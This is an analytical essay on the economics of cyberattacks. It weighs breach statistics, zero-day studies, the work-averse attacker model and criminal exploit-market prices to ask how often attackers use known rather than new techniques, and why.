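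The probability that a flaw would be exploited again roughly halved after 30 days without activity. It halved again by 90 days and once more by about nine months, to around an eighth of its starting value. After about a year, it was about the same as for a flaw that nobody had ever exploited. Verizon suggests that a defender who has to choose might do better to patch an unlisted flaw with recent activity than a listed one with none, which is awkward advice for anyone who relies on lists.

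Verizon's explanation is that attackers have to write exploits and maintain the systems that scan for vulnerable machines, and can keep up only so many at once. This is a version of the cost explanation, and it may be right. But part of the decline could also arise because some flaws are more useful to attackers than others, and a flaw that has been quiet for nine months is more likely to be one of the less useful ones. That would make the curve slope downwards even if attackers never lost interest in any particular flaw.

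### Flaws, attempts and breaches

Suppose two groups discover a flaw in a popular server program and break into 20 organisations before the maker releases a patch. Other groups then study the patch, work out how to exploit the flaw and break into another 180 organisations that were slow to install it. Over the next five years, automated tools try the same exploit millions of times and nearly always fail.

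How much of this was known depends on whether we count flaws, breaches or attempts, so people who quote low and high figures can be describing the same events. Counted by flaw, none of it was known, because the only flaw involved was a zero-day when attackers first used it. Counted by breach, 90% was known, because 180 of the 200 victims were breached through the flaw after it became public. Counted by attempt, almost 100% was known.

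The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which large organisations use to run their finances and store their documents. All three were zero-days at first. Kutscher reports that at least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch of April 2025, and that six more began exploiting it afterwards. For one of the SharePoint flaws behind ToolShell, the counts were at least two groups before the patches and three after. These counts don't show how many victims were compromised before and after the patches.

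The published data don't cover the three units equally. VulnCheck's timings, Mandiant's time-to-exploit and Google's annual count all concern flaws. Verizon's activity data concern attempts, and they can't measure the share of zero-days because they cover only flaws that CISA had already listed. Premise 1 is about breaches, and none of these sources reports when each breach happened relative to the disclosure of the flaw behind it.

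Phishing, credential abuse and pretexting began 35% of Verizon's breaches, and exploitation of software flaws began 31%. If 28.9% of the exploitation breaches happened before the flaw was published, the same as the share of flaws exploited before publication in VulnCheck's 2025 data, about 22 of those 31 points would involve flaws that were already public. Listed methods would then account for about 57% of all breaches, even if none of the 34% that Verizon doesn't itemise used a listed method. On this rough estimate, premise 1 holds under the narrow reading.

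The estimate assumes that each zero-day had as many victims before publication as each of the other flaws had in total. It could be too low, because many attackers use a zero-day sparingly to avoid giving it away, or too high, because some use one against as many organisations as they can reach before the patch. Listed methods would fall below half of all breaches only if the average zero-day had a little over two and a half times as many victims before publication as the average for other flaws.

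The Oracle flaw shows that such a ratio is possible. In 2025 attackers linked to the extortion brand CL0P exploited it, probably before a patch existed, to steal documents from many companies at once. The program they installed on victims' servers turned up in 3.2% of Mandiant's investigations that year, more than any other malware. Attackers got in through an exploit in 32% of the investigations where Mandiant could identify the entry point, so this campaign may account for about a tenth of the exploitation cases in Kutscher's data. A few more campaigns on that scale in the same year could push the listed share of breaches below half, even if the number of zero-days stayed the same.

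## What breach data cannot show

The estimate that listed methods account for about 57% of breaches covers only breaches that somebody noticed, investigated, coded and shared. Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber risk specialist, points out in an appendix to Verizon's 2026 DBIR that the report's 48% figure for ransomware likewise applies only to organisations that suffered a breach, detected it, and reported it or had someone else report it. If breaches that use new methods are left out more often than those that use known ones, attackers will look more conservative in the data than they are.

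### Intrusions that nobody notices

Much security software relies on signatures, which are patterns taken from attacks that someone has already analysed. An attack through an undisclosed flaw has no signature yet, so defenders are more likely to miss it.

If defenders detect new techniques less often than known ones, the real share of intrusions that use new techniques can be much larger than the recorded share. Suppose a year's records contain 97 intrusions that used known techniques and 3 that used new ones, and that defenders detect half of all intrusions by known techniques but only 5% of those by new ones. The 97 then represent 194 real intrusions (97 ÷ 0.5), and the 3 represent 60 (3 ÷ 0.05). New techniques account for 60 of the 254 real intrusions, or about 24%, but only 3% of the recorded ones.

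The result depends only on the ratio between the two detection rates. Rates of 40% and 4% would also put new techniques at 24% of all intrusions, because known techniques would still be ten times as likely to be detected. For new techniques to make up half of all intrusions, the ratio would have to be about 32 (97 ÷ 3). These rates are invented. The true ones can't be calculated from breach data, because that would require a count of undetected intrusions.

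Dwell time, the period between an intruder's arrival and discovery, offers some indirect evidence. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for Mandiant's investigations in 2025, with medians of nine days for ransomware and 122 for espionage. An intruder who can stay hidden for four months probably has a better chance of finishing and leaving unnoticed. Investigators can calculate dwell time only for intrusions they eventually find, so these medians leave out the best-hidden cases.

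But known techniques can be very hard to detect too. Mandiant investigated several intrusions in which an espionage group that it links to China installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network appliances. Backdoors are a very old idea, but this one escaped notice because the appliances couldn't run the monitoring software that companies install on their other machines. Someone who logs in with a stolen password can also look like an ordinary employee. The worked example applies only if new techniques are harder to detect than known ones on average.

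### Cases with no known beginning

Investigators who find an intrusion cannot always tell how it began. Kutscher's percentages for initial access methods cover only the investigations where Mandiant could identify one. In one quarter, 42% of Cisco Talos's cases involved inadequate logs or visibility, which suggests that investigators often cannot determine how attackers got in, although Talos's responders could still trace many of those cases.

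Untraced cases could have a large effect on the percentages. If Mandiant had failed to trace a quarter of its cases, the 32% it attributes to exploits would be 24% of all cases, and the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 49%. On the same assumption, if every traced case began with a listed technique and every untraced one with something new, listed techniques would account for 100% of traced cases but 75% of all cases, which is still a clear majority.

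The methodology appendix to Verizon's report treats "unknown" as "unmeasured". If a record doesn't show what kind of machine an intruder attacked, for example, the analysts leave that breach out when they count machines. The rule is reasonable, but applying the resulting percentages to all breaches assumes that the missing cases resemble the others. New methods may well be harder to reconstruct, and if so, they would be more common among the missing cases.

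The sample sizes give some idea of how much information is missing. Of 22,624 breaches, the chart of specific actions, such as using stolen credentials, covers 19,550, and the chart of specific targets, such as web servers, covers only 9,723. If missing information explains the whole difference, the analysts lacked a specific action for about 14% of breaches and a specific target for 57%.

The DBIR includes an incident only if the analysts know that it involved at least one of VERIS's seven broad categories of action. If a company discovers that an outsider has its customer records but can't tell whether hacking, malware, a dishonest employee or a mistake was responsible, the DBIR leaves the case out.

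Investigators may also classify an unexplained entry as a known technique. Mandiant typically counts a case as stolen credentials when the first evidence of the intrusion is a login with a valid account. The group behind BRICKSTORM probably captured passwords on a network device it had already compromised, then used them to reach the servers that manage a victim's virtual machines. An investigator without logs from the device would see only the login, and could record the case as stolen credentials even if the group had entered the device through a zero-day.

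### New behaviour under old headings

A coding scheme needs fairly stable categories so that people can compare one year with the next. Coders therefore tend to put anything unfamiliar in the nearest existing category.

Verizon describes ClickFix, the fake robot check, as a newer version of an old tactic and files it under baiting, along with fake download pages. That seems fair, but stopping people from copying commands out of a web page takes different defences from blocking a malicious download. A total for baiting doesn't show how much of each problem an organisation faces.

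Zero-days are a more serious problem because Mandiant counts an entry as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, and a flaw known only to the attacker doesn't have one. Until someone else identifies the flaw, an intrusion through it either remains untraced or goes into another category. The only zero-days in Mandiant's 32% are therefore ones that have since become public.

Verizon also has a large "Other" category, which ranks between ransomware (48%) and the use of stolen credentials (36%) among specific actions in breaches. According to the main text, "Other" contains nothing exotic, only hacking and malware that the analysts knew had occurred but couldn't classify properly because of limited visibility. The methodology appendix instead defines it as a known value that has no place in VERIS. The analysts are probably right that most of it is ordinary, and because a breach can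 have several actions, many of these breaches will also include familiar ones. But if the analysts couldn't see an action well enough to classify it, they have little basis for ruling out anything new.

According to the appendix, the analysts also suspect a fault in the data when they see an odd result, because a fault is more likely than a real discovery. This is sensible with data from so many contributors, but it means that they are more suspicious of a new kind of attack than a familiar one when deciding what to include in the findings.

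A change in how analysts classify breaches can alter the totals considerably even if attackers behave the same way. In the 2025 edition, network devices such as routers and firewalls were the target in 0.3% of breaches. For the 2026 edition, the analysts moved remote-access equipment from the server category into this one, which raised the previous year's figure to 1.5%. The new figure is 5%, so the increase is real, but it looks much larger when the two editions are compared as published.

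### Whose breaches count, and how many times

The analysts call their data "a sample of convenience" because they use what contributors and public sources can provide. They say publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter the dataset and classified ones less likely. They also warn that ransomware may be over-represented because examples are easy to obtain.

Changes in contributors and the bulk collection of campaigns could also have shifted the entry figures substantially. A campaign with 500 victims would make up about 2.5% of the breaches in the entry chart. Roughly 2,750 extra breaches that began with exploitation would raise exploitation's share from 20% to 31%, if everything else stayed the same. Half a dozen campaigns of that size could account for the whole increase, although the DBIR does not establish that they did.

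Bulk collection doesn't consistently favour known techniques. If the attackers in a large campaign used a zero-day, adding all their victims would increase the share of new methods. More generally, counting breaches weights attackers by their number of victims. A gang that uses an old exploit on 500 companies has chosen its technique once but appears in the data 500 times, while an espionage group that develops a new method to enter one ministry appears once, if at all. Counting breaches is right for Premise 1, which is about breaches, but it is a poor guide to how often attackers choose something new.

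Some reported ransomware victims may not exist. Verizon compared the victims that ransomware groups named publicly with payments into the groups' known cryptocurrency wallets. For the median group, about 9% of named victims appeared to have paid, whereas other data suggest that 31% of ransomware victims pay. The analysts suspect that gangs invent some victims and recycle others to improve their reputations. The 9% could also be low because victims who pay quickly may never be named. If invented victims get into breach data, they inflate the count of ransomware attacks, which usually start with known techniques.

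### Zero-day attacks found in old records

Researchers can look for unnoticed attacks by waiting until a flaw becomes public and then searching old records for signs that someone had already used it. Bilge and Dumitras did this in *Before We Knew It* (2012) with data from the antivirus company Symantec.

Bilge and Dumitras started with publicly disclosed flaws in Windows and in programs that run on it. Symantec's descriptions of malware showed which signatures corresponded to which flaws, and its antivirus records contained fingerprints of the files that matched those signatures. They then looked for the same fingerprints in a record of programs downloaded since February 2008 onto 11 million real computers, whose owners had agreed to share the information. If a matching file appeared before the flaw became public, they counted the flaw as a zero-day.

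"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months. Some may have lasted longer, because the download records didn't go back far enough to show when they began.

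Bilge and Dumitras's method also found only seven of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already reported from the same period. The total of 31 comes from the paper, although its yearly figures add up to 43. Many exploits were hidden in documents, which the download records didn't cover, or changed their fingerprints with each copy. Others were used against so few organisations that even 11 million computers might not include one of the targets.

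The overlap between the two lists allows a rough estimate of the total number of zero-days. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the estimate is 18 × 31 ÷ 7, or about 80, compared with 42 on the two lists combined. It will be too low if both methods tend to miss attacks on very few targets, and too high if the two methods are good at finding different kinds of attack. It also doesn't cover flaws that were still secret when the study ended.

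Most of the victims, however, were hit through only a few flaws. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected only 236 computers between them before disclosure, while the other three affected nearly two million, almost all through two flaws. The counts for those two flaws are also the least certain, because a signature can cover a whole family of malware, and an early version of a worm may have spread by other means before its creators added the exploit. The method would wrongly count that early version as a zero-day attack.

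Most hidden zero-days would barely change the share of victims attacked through known flaws if they were counted, but a few widely used ones could change it a great deal. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks through the zero-days they studied increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure. This suggests that even a flaw that begins as a zero-day is mostly exploited once it is public. But they counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so some of the increase may come from the change in measurement.

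The study is also old. It covers files on Windows computers between 2008 and 2011, whereas the flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were in internet-facing servers. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, draws on a collection of more than 200 zero-day flaws and reports that such flaws can remain undetected for years.

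A collection of flaws can show that an attacker may be able to use a secret flaw for a long time, but not how many victims the flaws were used against.

### Why the gap may be smaller

Many hidden attacks become known because the attackers reveal them. Ransomware is the clearest case, since a gang that wants payment has to contact its victim. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker. Victims are about as likely to learn of a ransomware attack that used a new method of entry as one that used an old method.

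These cases therefore provide a partial check on detection bias, and the techniques used to gain entry appear mostly familiar. Kutscher attributes 30% of the ransomware cases with a known entry point to prior compromise, 27% to exploits and 20% to brute force (automated password guessing). Stolen credentials and malicious or compromised websites account for 10% each, leaving 3% for everything else. Some of the exploits may have been zero-days, but there is no sign of a large group of unfamiliar techniques.

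Outsiders also find intrusions that victims have missed. Police, security companies and other third parties alerted the victim in 34% of Mandiant's cases, so the record doesn't depend entirely on the victim's own software. The main techniques are also much the same in data from Verizon, Mandiant and Talos, despite their different clients. This suggests that differences between the samples don't explain the pattern, but it is weaker evidence against a detection bias, because investigators at all three may miss the same techniques.

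Other biases make known techniques look less common than they are. If someone guesses the password to a small firm's email account, reads a few messages and leaves, the firm may never notice or may simply change the password. Verizon suggests that basic web application attacks may have risen in its latest data partly because its contributors can now see low-effort attacks better. If so, earlier editions missed some of them. Zero-days, by contrast, attract researchers and publicity once discovered, so investigators may go back and find victims who would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

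### How large a gap premise 1 can survive

On the broad reading, premise 1 is still fairly easy to defend despite all of this, but partly because the categories are broad enough to include even an operation that is new in how an AI agent links the steps.

The narrow reading, which requires the particular flaw to have been public, is less certain. An estimated 57% of breaches began with listed methods and about 9% with zero-days, and Verizon doesn't itemise the other 34%. If we set the 34% aside, listed methods would lose their majority only if breaches through them were more than about six times as likely to enter the record as zero-day breaches. If all of the 34% used listed methods, that ratio would have to exceed ten, the ratio in the worked example. If none of them did, a ratio of about 1.3 would be enough.

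A tenfold gap across all breaches seems unlikely, because ransomware makes up about half of them and is usually obvious to the victim. If the gap applies only to the other half, and zero-days have the same recorded share in both halves, listed methods would account for about 54% of real breaches with the unitemised cases set aside. That share would rise to 65% if all the unitemised cases used listed methods. Premise 1 would still hold, but by a much smaller margin than in the raw figures.

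Known techniques probably outnumber new ones by the widest margin in extortion and the narrowest in espionage. Spies have good reason to stay hidden after a theft, and some of their victims are governments that classify the details. State-affiliated groups already account for close to 15% of the breaches by outside attackers in Verizon's data, and they are the most likely to have the money and patience to develop new techniques.

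## Why attackers reuse what they have: costs, profits and prices

Premise 2 of the argument is that attackers use known techniques because of cost. A simple profit calculation makes the claim precise enough to test against attack records and the prices criminals charge each other.

### When a new exploit pays

An attacker's profit from using one technique on many targets is roughly:

profit = (targets × success rate × value per success) − fixed cost − (targets × cost per target) − expected cost of being caught

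The fixed cost is what the attacker spends once to obtain the technique, however many targets they use it on. For a software flaw, this covers finding the flaw and writing a reliable exploit, or buying one. The cost per target is close to zero for an email but may be an hour's labor for a phone call. The value per success is what the attacker gains, which can be far less than the victim loses.

The expected cost of being caught is hard to measure, and Carlini and colleagues leave it out of a similar formula, which lucavauda restates in *Failure got cheap*. But attackers do respond to this cost. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) notes that Russian criminals write malware that spares computers in former Soviet countries to avoid attracting the attention of local authorities.

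An attacker who already has a working exploit has already paid its fixed cost. If a new exploit would have the same running costs and the same risk, it pays only when:

targets × gain in success rate × value per success > fixed cost of the new exploit

Suppose a gang can reach 10,000 computers, makes $50 from each one it infects, and would have to spend $200,000 on a new exploit. Each extra percentage point of success brings 100 more infections, or $5,000. The new exploit is therefore profitable only if it raises the success rate by more than 40 percentage points. If the old exploit still works on 60% of the computers, a new one that worked on all of them would only recover its cost.

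Patching lowers the old exploit's success rate and can eventually make the purchase worthwhile. If the old exploit worked on 80% of the computers at first, and the new one would also work on 80%, the gang should switch once the old one works on fewer than 40%. That happens when half of the vulnerable owners have patched. If the same fraction of the remaining owners patch each week, and 90% have patched within six months, the gang reaches that point in about eight weeks. If it takes three years for 90% to patch, the gang can keep using the old exploit for nearly 11 months.

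Slow patching therefore favours reuse. Having more targets makes reuse less attractive, because a gang that could reach 100,000 computers would need a gain of only four points to justify the same $200,000.

### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, propose a theory of when attackers change exploits. A work-averse attacker keeps using an existing exploit until a new one would add more profit than it costs. The model covers mass attackers, who target many machines of modest value and mostly take their exploits from a shared pool. It does not cover specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

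The mathematics comes from the economist Nancy Stokey's work on decisions with a large one-off cost, where the best policy is often to do nothing for a long time and then make an abrupt change. In the model, an exploit initially works on a fraction θ of N machines. Owners patch at rate λ, so N × θ × e^(−λt) machines are still exposed after time t. Each machine brings in revenue r, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. A new exploit costs C and extends the attacker's reach by a further fraction of the machines, Δθ. The best time to introduce it is:

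T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N]

C/r is the cost of the exploit measured in machines, and the rest of the bracket is a discounted count of the extra machines it would reach. The attacker waits a long time when an exploit is expensive and would reach few extra machines. An attacker who could write exploits at no cost would have no reason to wait. Allodi and colleagues treat that as a special case, but many security standards assume something close to it about every attacker.

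In this formula, faster patching (a higher λ) makes the wait longer. In the $200,000 example, the new exploit won back machines that the old one had lost. In the formula, it adds only machines that the old one never reached, and if their owners patch quickly, it has less time to earn back its cost. The formula therefore supports the idea that high fixed costs delay new exploits. It does not support the idea that attackers wait because patching is slow, although Allodi and colleagues describe them as waiting until patches have made the old exploit less effective.

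The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one exploit for each version of a program, because a second exploit for the same version reaches no extra machines. It also predicts that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and will take more than 100 days to replace a working exploit.

To test this, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, which they collected in 2013 and which cover up to three years for each computer. They matched the attack signatures to CVEs, dropping 112 of the 1,573 because each could refer to several flaws. They then paired earlier and later attacks on similar computers, and recorded the delay between them and how many computers had received the same pair. This gave about 2.3 million rows of data.

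If attackers are work-averse, a later attack should usually exploit the same flaw as the earlier one. Switching to a different flaw in another version of the same program should be less common, and switching to a different flaw in the same version should be rarest. Reusing the same flaw was the most common pattern in all four kinds of software examined. The full ordering held for browser plugins. Office software had no switches of either kind to compare, and for servers the two kinds were too close in frequency to separate.

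The Internet Explorer data contradicted the prediction, because attackers switched flaws within a version more often than between versions. This result depended on a single pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, and without that pair the data matched the predicted order. The published exploit for one flaw was nearly a copy of the exploit for the other with the variables renamed, so the second took almost no work to write. Allodi and colleagues reached this explanation after seeing the result, which makes it weaker than a successful prediction, but a second exploit that takes so little work is consistent with a cost model.

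Attackers also kept using the same exploits for years. The next attack on a computer became more likely to use a different flaw than the same one only after about 800 days. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

The regressions provide weaker evidence. With controls for the type of user, every effect has the predicted sign, but the model explains only about 13% of the variation in how many computers were attacked. Some of the predictions are also weak tests. When the second exploit was easy to write, about 37% fewer computers received the pair of attacks. Allodi and colleagues had predicted a decrease, because a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to cover its cost. But cost-conscious attackers might also be expected to use cheap exploits more widely, so an increase would have been just as easy to explain.

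Allodi and colleagues also consider whether new exploits are scarce because only a few people can write them. They doubt it, because criminal markets have many competing sellers, though they couldn't observe the developers directly. Reuse may also happen without anyone deciding on it. Their data include CVE-2008-4250, a vulnerability that the Conficker worm used to copy itself from machine to machine. A worm that its makers have abandoned can leave the same records as an attacker who has compared the costs and chosen to wait. Symantec's signatures were also more likely to recognise old exploits than new ones, so the records probably exaggerate reuse.

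### Why most people escape most attacks

The work-averse model is about fixed costs, but the cost per target can also rule a technique out. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks into scalable ones, whose total cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, and targeted ones, which take effort for each person. Email phishing is scalable. Once the infrastructure is in place, sending ten million messages costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

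Phishing messages that use personal details work better than generic ones. Herley cites success rates of 72% and 16%, a 4.5-fold advantage. But a mass attacker may reach 100,000 times as many people, so a targeted attacker would need victims worth about 22,000 times as much on average to earn the same amount. Such victims exist, but finding them has to cost less than the attacker earns from them.

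In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley compares the difficulty of finding profitable victims to that of medical screening. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to be profitable. The attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. By comparison, a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to give a positive result in a woman who has breast cancer as in one who doesn't, and doctors have had decades and millions of cases to improve it.

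Florêncio and Herley apply the same reasoning to weak security habits in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Most people have weak links in their defences and come to no harm in a given year, even though security advice often assumes that an attacker will find anyone's weakest link. One of their examples is a bank password based on the name of the customer's dog. Suppose it costs $1 to find out the name of one person's dog, one person in 5,000 uses it as a bank password, and each account yields $500. Researching a million people would cost $1 million and open 200 accounts, which would bring in $100,000. An attacker would make a large profit by researching only those 200 people, but no attacker knows in advance who they are.

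Attackers may avoid a technique because it loses money, even if no defender has listed it or done anything to stop it. In that case, its absence from breach data doesn't show how well defenders would cope if the technique became cheaper.

Some of Herley's assumptions about value are now out of date. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* describes turning access into money as the main difficulty for criminals and mentions ransomware only as one possible strategy. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the stolen money and sends it on by a method that can't be reversed. Each mule lasts for only one or two transfers. Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim pays the attacker directly, and it now features in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data.

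Under the profit formula, an attacker can justify spending an afternoon talking to a company's help desk if the company will pay hundreds of thousands of dollars. This may be why voice phishing, which takes effort for every victim, accounted for 11% of Mandiant's traced intrusions in 2025. The technique was already well known, but the payment had probably increased.

### Attackers with other aims

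Herley's analysis covers only attackers who want money. Allodi and colleagues allow for other rewards, such as admiration on hacker forums. But if anything an attacker might want can count as value, no choice of target or technique could contradict the model. The model remains testable only where we can estimate the value independently or see how attackers behave when costs change.

In *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, Allodi and Etalle (2017) describe several attackers who don't fit the usual assumptions. Activists may time an attack on a government to coincide with a controversial law, regardless of when the attack would cost least. A human rights activist may deface a company's website but refuse to take its customers' data. Others may prefer an attack that will almost certainly succeed to one that would do far more damage but might fail.

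An attacker's patience also matters. Allodi and Etalle model an attack on an industrial control system in two phases. The attacker first breaks into the office network, usually with ready-made tools, and may then spend weeks or months working towards the machinery. In their numerical example, the whole target is worth 1,000. The first phase costs 100, and the second costs another 200 and succeeds 80% of the time. Delayed rewards lose value quickly, at a discount rate of 0.8 per period.

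If the first phase yields 20% of the value, the second is worth starting only if it will take less than about 1.5 periods, and this limit falls to about 0.6 if the first phase yields 60%. A state that can wait indefinitely hardly discounts the future, so in the 20% case it can expect to gain about 440 from the second phase (80% of 800, minus 200), however long it takes. Criminals and states could therefore make opposite choices about the same network even if both were rational.

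Attackers also lack information. An intruder who doesn't know how a network is laid out can't work out the most profitable route through it, and may try whatever tools they already have. This would produce a lot of reuse even if attackers never weighed costs against profits, so reuse alone is poor evidence that they do.

### Prices on a criminal exploit market

Prices are a more direct test than attack counts because they show what attackers have to pay. Allodi spent about six months building a credible false identity to get into a Russian criminal forum, which he calls RuMarket to protect that identity. He recorded what its members sold between July 2010 and April 2017. His sample has 89 exploits for 57 flaws, which 22 sellers offered in 38 packages.

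Nearly all of the flaws targeted by exploits on the forum were already public. The forum enforced rules about these flaws, and its administrators blocked one seller who wanted $3,000 for an exploit that they expected to be public within a day. Packages sold as standalone exploits had a median price of $3,000 and ranged from $100 to $8,000. Exploit kits, which are web servers that try several exploits on each visitor, had a median rent of $400 and were typically rented for two or three weeks.

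These prices look too low to make attackers very reluctant to buy exploits. For the gang with 10,000 targets worth $50 each, a $3,000 exploit pays for itself if it raises the success rate by 0.6 percentage points. Either something other than cost holds mass attackers back, or they earn far less than $50 from an ordinary computer.

The second seems more likely. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites a price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At that rate, a buyer who planned to resell machines would need about 17,000 to 30,000 extra infections to recover $3,000, more than the gang's total number of targets. Some buyers could surely make more by stealing from the machines instead of reselling them, and these prices date from around 2011. Still, they show how a $3,000 exploit can be too expensive for a mass attacker.

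New exploits arrived on the market slowly, as the work-averse model predicts. The median gap between new exploits for the same software maker was 175 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 401 days. Exploits appeared on RuMarket a median of 93 days after the flaw became public. That delay was shrinking by about 30% a year, though, so sellers were getting faster well before AI could have helped them.

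Allodi also checked which exploits Symantec had recorded attackers later using at scale. Of the 78 that had been on sale for at least a year, 66 turned up in Symantec's records. After adjusting for the severity of the flaw and how much discussion the package attracted on the forum, doubling the package's price roughly halved the odds of its exploits turning up. This fits the cost explanation well, but it depends on only 12 exploits missing from those records, and the reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 9% to 73%. Buyers of expensive exploits may also have used them on only a few victims, where Symantec was unlikely to notice.

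Java provides the study's best evidence of how attackers respond when a method stops working. Java exploits were the most common new exploits on RuMarket in its early years. In 2013 Oracle tightened Java's default security settings, and the main web browsers began to block plugins such as Java. The supply of new Java exploits then collapsed, while sellers kept releasing exploits for Microsoft and Adobe software at a steady rate.

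Attackers who traded on RuMarket apparently moved on promptly when returns fell. This supports premise 2, because attackers who knew only one method or never thought about profit would have had no reason to do so. But the RuMarket traders moved to other familiar targets, and the episode doesn't show what they would have done if Microsoft and Adobe had closed off their software in the same year.

Prices followed a similar pattern. When an exploit's age doubled, its price fell by about 61% if it targeted Java but only about 5% if it targeted Microsoft software. The profit formula would predict this difference, because an exploit keeps its value if many machines remain vulnerable to it. The exact Java figure is unreliable, since it comes from only five exploits.

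### The price and lifetime of a secret flaw

RuMarket offers almost no evidence on zero-days. In a preliminary sample of 50 posts, Allodi found one advertisement for a zero-day and no sign that anyone had bought it. Bug bounties, the published rewards that software makers pay for reports of undisclosed flaws, are a rough substitute. Most rewards for flaws in Google's Chrome browser were $1,000 or less, according to figures Allodi cites, compared with a median price of about $2,000 for an exploit on RuMarket.

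The comparison is loose because the goods are different. Google was buying information about a flaw that nobody else was known to have, while RuMarket's customers were mostly buying working code for a publicly known flaw. Criminals paid more for the code than Google paid for the information, which suggests that reliable code accounts for much of an exploit's value.

Rewards for the hardest targets are now much higher. In October 2025 Apple raised its top award to $2 million, for a chain of exploits that could do what commercial spyware does to a phone. No mass attack on computers worth a few cents or even $50 each could justify that price, and the attackers who do buy zero-days go after other kinds of target.

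The 2017 RAND study examined a collection of secret flaws before AI could help find them. On average, the flaws remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years after discovery, although a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. Once someone had found a flaw, writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. At an illustrative rate of $1,500 a day for a specialist, that work would cost $33,000, not counting the time spent finding the flaw and looking for others without success.

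At $33,000, the gang with 10,000 targets worth $50 each would need a gain of only 6.6 percentage points to cover the cost of the exploit. A lifetime of nearly seven years would make the exploit more attractive, but few flaws would stay secret that long in a mass attack. Bilge and Dumitras found that zero-days already in use lasted a median of eight months before disclosure, and most of those had reached very few computers. RAND measured lifetimes from the discovery of a flaw, so they include any years in which the owner barely used it.

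Each use of a secret flaw may therefore expose it and destroy its future value, a loss the simple formula leaves out. Trying an old exploit carries no such risk, so an attacker who has both should generally try the old one first and save the zero-day for targets where nothing else works. That would explain why Salt Typhoon was still using a flaw from 2023 against telecommunications companies.

### Stolen logins and the division of labour

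An attacker who logs in with someone else's password needs no exploit, and can buy the password instead of stealing it. Much of the supply comes from infostealers, malware that copies the passwords saved in a victim's browser along with session tokens, the small files that keep a user logged in. A stolen token can let an attacker into an account without the password or the second proof of identity. One infection can yield dozens of logins, which the thief can sell together without knowing what most of them give access to.

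Stolen logins have long been cheap. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* reports that bank logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, so a login to an account holding $1,000 would have sold for less than $10. Herley attributes the low price to a shortage of money mules, which left most stolen logins unusable. A company employee's login has a different value because a buyer who plans to extort the company doesn't need a mule.

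Infostealers also partly solve Herley's search problem. An attacker who wants a rich victim no longer has to research thousands of people to find one, because a saved login usually comes with the address of the site it opens. Anyone holding a million stolen logins can search them for the names of large companies. An initial access broker can then test the promising logins, get into the network and sell the access to a ransomware gang, which doesn't have to find its own way in.

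Such specialisation lowers the break-even point by spreading the fixed cost. If a developer spends $200,000 on an exploit and rents it to 20 gangs, each gang has to pay only $10,000. A gang with 10,000 targets of its own, worth $50 each, would then need the exploit to raise its success rate by just over two percentage points instead of 40.

The same arrangement can keep old techniques in use or spread new ones. On RuMarket, about 80% of the exploits in standalone packages were new to the market each year, and some of them later reappeared in exploit kits. Three-quarters of the exploits that sellers repackaged were back on sale within 184 days of their first appearance. Attackers who would never have invested in developing an exploit themselves could therefore keep using known techniques until someone rented them a new exploit.

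In Mandiant's cases, the median time between a broker gaining access to a company's network and handing it to a gang fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds by 2025. Nobody can advertise access, find a buyer and agree a price that quickly, so the two sides must have settled the terms in advance and automated the transfer. The prices that brokers advertise on forums therefore probably don't reflect much of the trade.

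This division of labour also makes it harder to separate two of the explanations for reuse, that attackers can't do anything new and that they won't pay for it. A gang with no technical skill can rent an exploit kit or buy access to a network, so what it can do depends largely on what others will sell and at what price. That supports premise 2 as long as new techniques remain expensive, but it also means that if they became cheaper to develop, unskilled attackers would benefit as well as the few who can write an exploit.

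## When attackers pay for something new

The cost explanation also predicts when attackers will abandon old methods. Under the break-even rule, a new exploit's fixed cost can be justified by a large enough number of targets, gain in success rate or value per success. A single target may be very valuable, one flaw may open thousands of organisations, or the old method may have stopped working, making almost any replacement an improvement. Attackers have paid for something new in all these situations, though sometimes it was only a new flaw, or a more laborious technique that defenders already knew.

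### One target worth the price

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, is the best-known case. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on removable drives, and it exploited several flaws that were still secret. Its makers couldn't switch to a target with weaker security, as most criminals can.

A government that buys commercial spyware has a similar problem. To read one journalist's messages, it has to get into that journalist's phone, which may be fully up to date. Apple's $2 million award gives a rough idea of what a suitable chain of exploits is worth. If a spyware company pays that much and has 20 government customers, each watching ten phones, the exploits cost $10,000 per phone. That is far too much for a mass attacker but affordable for an intelligence agency.

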